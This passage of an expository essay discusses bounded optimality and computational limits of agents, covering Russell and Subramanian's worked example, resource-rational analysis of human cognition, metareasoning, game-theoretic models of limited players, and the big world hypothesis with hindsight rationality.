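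Chess shows why the definition includes the machine. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. No one can build a perfect player if perfection is defined without regard to thinking time. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$, and at least one of them must get the best results in tournament play.

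The most extreme perfect player is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and weights each program describing one by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that this ideal leaves out the agent's own computation, even though a world with a short description can take an enormous amount of work to predict.

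An example by Russell and Subramanian illustrates the difference between machine and program. An agent has three rules for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then has to use the best answer it has finished, if any. The 5-second rule finishes before the deadline half the time, so on its own it earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column shows what would happen if the machine ran twice as fast.

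| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second rule | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

No program made of these rules can earn more than 0.25 on the original machine, so an agent using the 5-second rule is bounded-optimal even though it ignores a more accurate rule. A faster machine alone raises the agent's reward to 0.375, but the designer must also change the program to reach 0.455.

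Dividing limitations between the machine and the program handles several of the hard cases better. Disk size belongs to the machine, and the choice of parameters belongs to the program. An emergency stop in the software is also part of the program, but it is a defect only if a program without it would do better on the same machine. If the score includes crashes and there is no time to plan around obstacles, the best program may well include an emergency stop.

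Russell and Subramanian can construct the best program for simple tasks with deadlines, such as sorting letters by their handwritten addresses before the next letter arrives, but not for chess. They therefore also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, with some fixed increase in the machine's speed, it would do as well as the best program on the original machine, however hard the task becomes.

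### People as bounded-optimal agents

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people, with the brain in place of the machine. The researcher assumes that people use the brain's limited time and capacity as well as possible. Some apparent errors of judgement may then result from sensible shortcuts.

The assumption is useful because infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behaviour, and it rules out the wasteful ones. It serves as the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer needs. Lieder and Griffiths treat the brain's limits as fixed, but add that a researcher may have to redo the analysis if development or exhaustion changes those limits a lot.

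The usual reason for expecting people to use their brains so well is that evolution and learning have adapted them to do so. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* objects that this only moves the difficulty to the process of adaptation, and proves that the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve is itself intractable. The objection also applies to designers, since someone has to find the bounded-optimal program before a robot can run it.

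### When thinking is one of the choices

A restricted policy space treats limited computation as a fact about the agent, like a missing wheel. Another approach lets the agent decide how much to compute and charges it for the time. Suppose a robot can choose a pass after a one-second look, which is right 60% of the time, or after five seconds of planning, which is right 80% of the time. If the right pass is worth 1 and each second costs $c$, planning is better when

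$$0.8-5c>0.6-c,\qquad\text{that is, when } c<0.05.$$

An observer can tell a robot built with only the quick look from one that can choose to plan by changing the penalty for delay. The robot that can choose will plan when the penalty is small and take the quick look when it is large, while the other will take the quick look in both cases.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives the general rule, known as *rational metareasoning*. The agent chooses the computation $c$ with the highest value of

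$$\max_a E_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)]-\text{cost}(c),$$

where $p_c(x\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$, as estimated by that computation. In data from online chess, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found that players do spend more time on moves where thinking helps more, and that they take the cost of time into account. A fixed limit on planning would not predict this. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to decisions over time, with mental resources that an agent chooses and pays for.

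Larson and Sandholm brought such choices into game theory in 2001. In Bowling and Veloso's account of their work, two agents each have a problem too hard to solve completely and could also gain by solving a joint problem. Each agent divides its computing time among its own problem, the other agent's problem and the joint problem. At a deadline, it either uses its own solution or bargains over a joint one. In a *deliberation equilibrium*, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, including how it spends its computing time.

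Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a more general theory in which each player chooses a program and the program's complexity reduces the player's payoff. In their version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, programs that randomise incur a slightly larger penalty. A player is only willing to mix moves that earn the same payoff before the penalty, so it does better by always playing one of them. No player therefore randomises, and no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. A small penalty for randomising leaves the game without an equilibrium, just as it would be if the players couldn't randomise at all.

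Bowling and Veloso say that the two approaches solve different problems. Larson and Sandholm study decisions that are complicated because computation is scarce, and ask how an agent should use it. Bowling and Veloso start with a game that is already complicated, in which a designer limits the agent to make learning possible, and ask whether players with those limits can settle into an equilibrium. They connect this difference with the fact that restricted equilibria may not exist. Halpern and Pass's example shows that an equilibrium is also not guaranteed when players choose their computation.

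Choosing how much to think also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian object that picking the best computation for a decision is often harder than the decision itself. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the designer chooses the whole program in advance, including any rule for when to stop thinking. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) accepts the regress but tries to limit it. Deciding how much to compute should take much less computation than choosing an action usually does, and that computation should count towards the total if it isn't negligible.

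### What the catalogue leaves out

Bowling and Veloso define limitations broadly enough to include almost anything that goes wrong, but list only common ones. For instance, they mention sensor noise but discuss only state aliasing. Some of the limitations they leave out also fall outside their two models.

Suppose a robot believes that its passes roll twice as far as they do. It may play perfectly for the world it believes in, but that world isn't an implicit game, because no mixture of the robot's real actions produces such passes. The robot also isn't missing any policies, and it may correct its mistake after a few bad passes. Only false beliefs about rewards fit the division easily, as in Procaccia and Rosenschein's work.

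Limited foresight is also hard to place in this division. An implicit game can change a player's rewards but not how many moves ahead the player counts them. A designer could invent rewards that reproduce a short-sighted agent's choices, but would first have to know those choices.

An agent that runs out of computation is even harder to describe. A chess program may choose different moves in the same position, depending on the time left on its clock and the speed of its processor. The state would therefore have to include the clock, and the description of the agent would have to include the machine it runs on.

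Game theorists had models for some of these cases before 2004. Bayesian games cover players who don't know one another's rewards, and finite automata represent players with limited memory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, players without such limits defect throughout, because cooperating in the last round gains them nothing and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that automata can have an almost fully cooperative equilibrium if their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, which leaves both players better off than if they defected throughout.

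### A world that is always bigger

The catalogue presents limitations as departures from an ideal that an agent might reach if nothing held it back. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024), as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". If so, no repair or redesign would let the agent reach that ideal. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a small agent must therefore keep choosing what to take in, remember and discard.

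Bowling himself has since moved towards this view. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a world too complex for an agent to represent will seem to change unpredictably. They would therefore stop measuring such an agent against a fixed optimal policy. Instead, they propose *hindsight rationality*, which compares the agent with what it could have done in the situations it actually met. For a given change to its policy, the agent's average regret over $T$ steps is

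$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\text{reward from step } t \text{ with the change}-\text{reward from step } t \text{ without it}\big),$$

where each reward covers a limited stretch of the future. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of changes if its regret for every one of them approaches zero.

Suppose the goalkeeper, which saves 60% of shots on the side it dives to, faces 20 kicks to its left and then 80 to its right. If it stops learning during the first 20, it keeps diving left and saves 12 shots on average. Always diving right would have saved an average of 48, so its regret is 0.36 saves per kick. If it keeps learning and starts diving right after the first ten kicks to that side, it saves 54 on average, more than any fixed policy could.

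One objection Bowling and Elelimy answer is that an agent can't observe what it would have earned by acting differently. They reply that it can estimate this if it randomises enough. Exploration, which the 2004 catalogue lists as a limitation, is therefore part of how an agent checks its own play. They concede that regret can't rank agents, since two agents may meet quite different situations.

Their measure can also understate an agent's failures. A robot that drives into a corner and gets stuck has high regret for the moments before it got stuck but none afterwards, because nothing it does there matters. So its average regret shrinks towards zero the longer it stays.

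In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues object to imposing limits on agents by hand, for example by restricting their policy space. Such limits can be arbitrary, and they hide the benefit of building a larger agent. They instead model the agent as a finite part of a world that can carry out any computation, much as a pattern of cells is part of Conway's Game of Life. They prove that, however large the agent is, its finite internal state prevents it from producing some sequences of behaviour.

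In another experiment, agents were trained to seek experiences that they could predict only by continuing to learn. An agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. Standard nonlinear networks failed, but networks with purely linear layers kept finding such experiences, and larger ones did better. These agents observed only their own actions, so the experiment shows that some networks struggle to keep learning, not that the world is too big for them.

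An agent can be smaller than the world without being limited in every game. For example, any robot that can draw a fair random number can play the equilibrium policy in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The big world hypothesis therefore matters for tasks like real soccer, but hardly at all for the small games in which Bowling and Veloso tested their theory.

The *platonic representation hypothesis* offers a rival view of the large tasks, in which AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reasons that if this is right, an agent trained in a sufficiently good learned simulator should be able to act in the real world without further learning. The agent would need to store only the rules that generate the world, not the whole world. Good tests of the big world view are scarce. Kumar and colleagues found that existing artificial environments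 often change in unnatural ways and don't capture the difference in size between agent and world.
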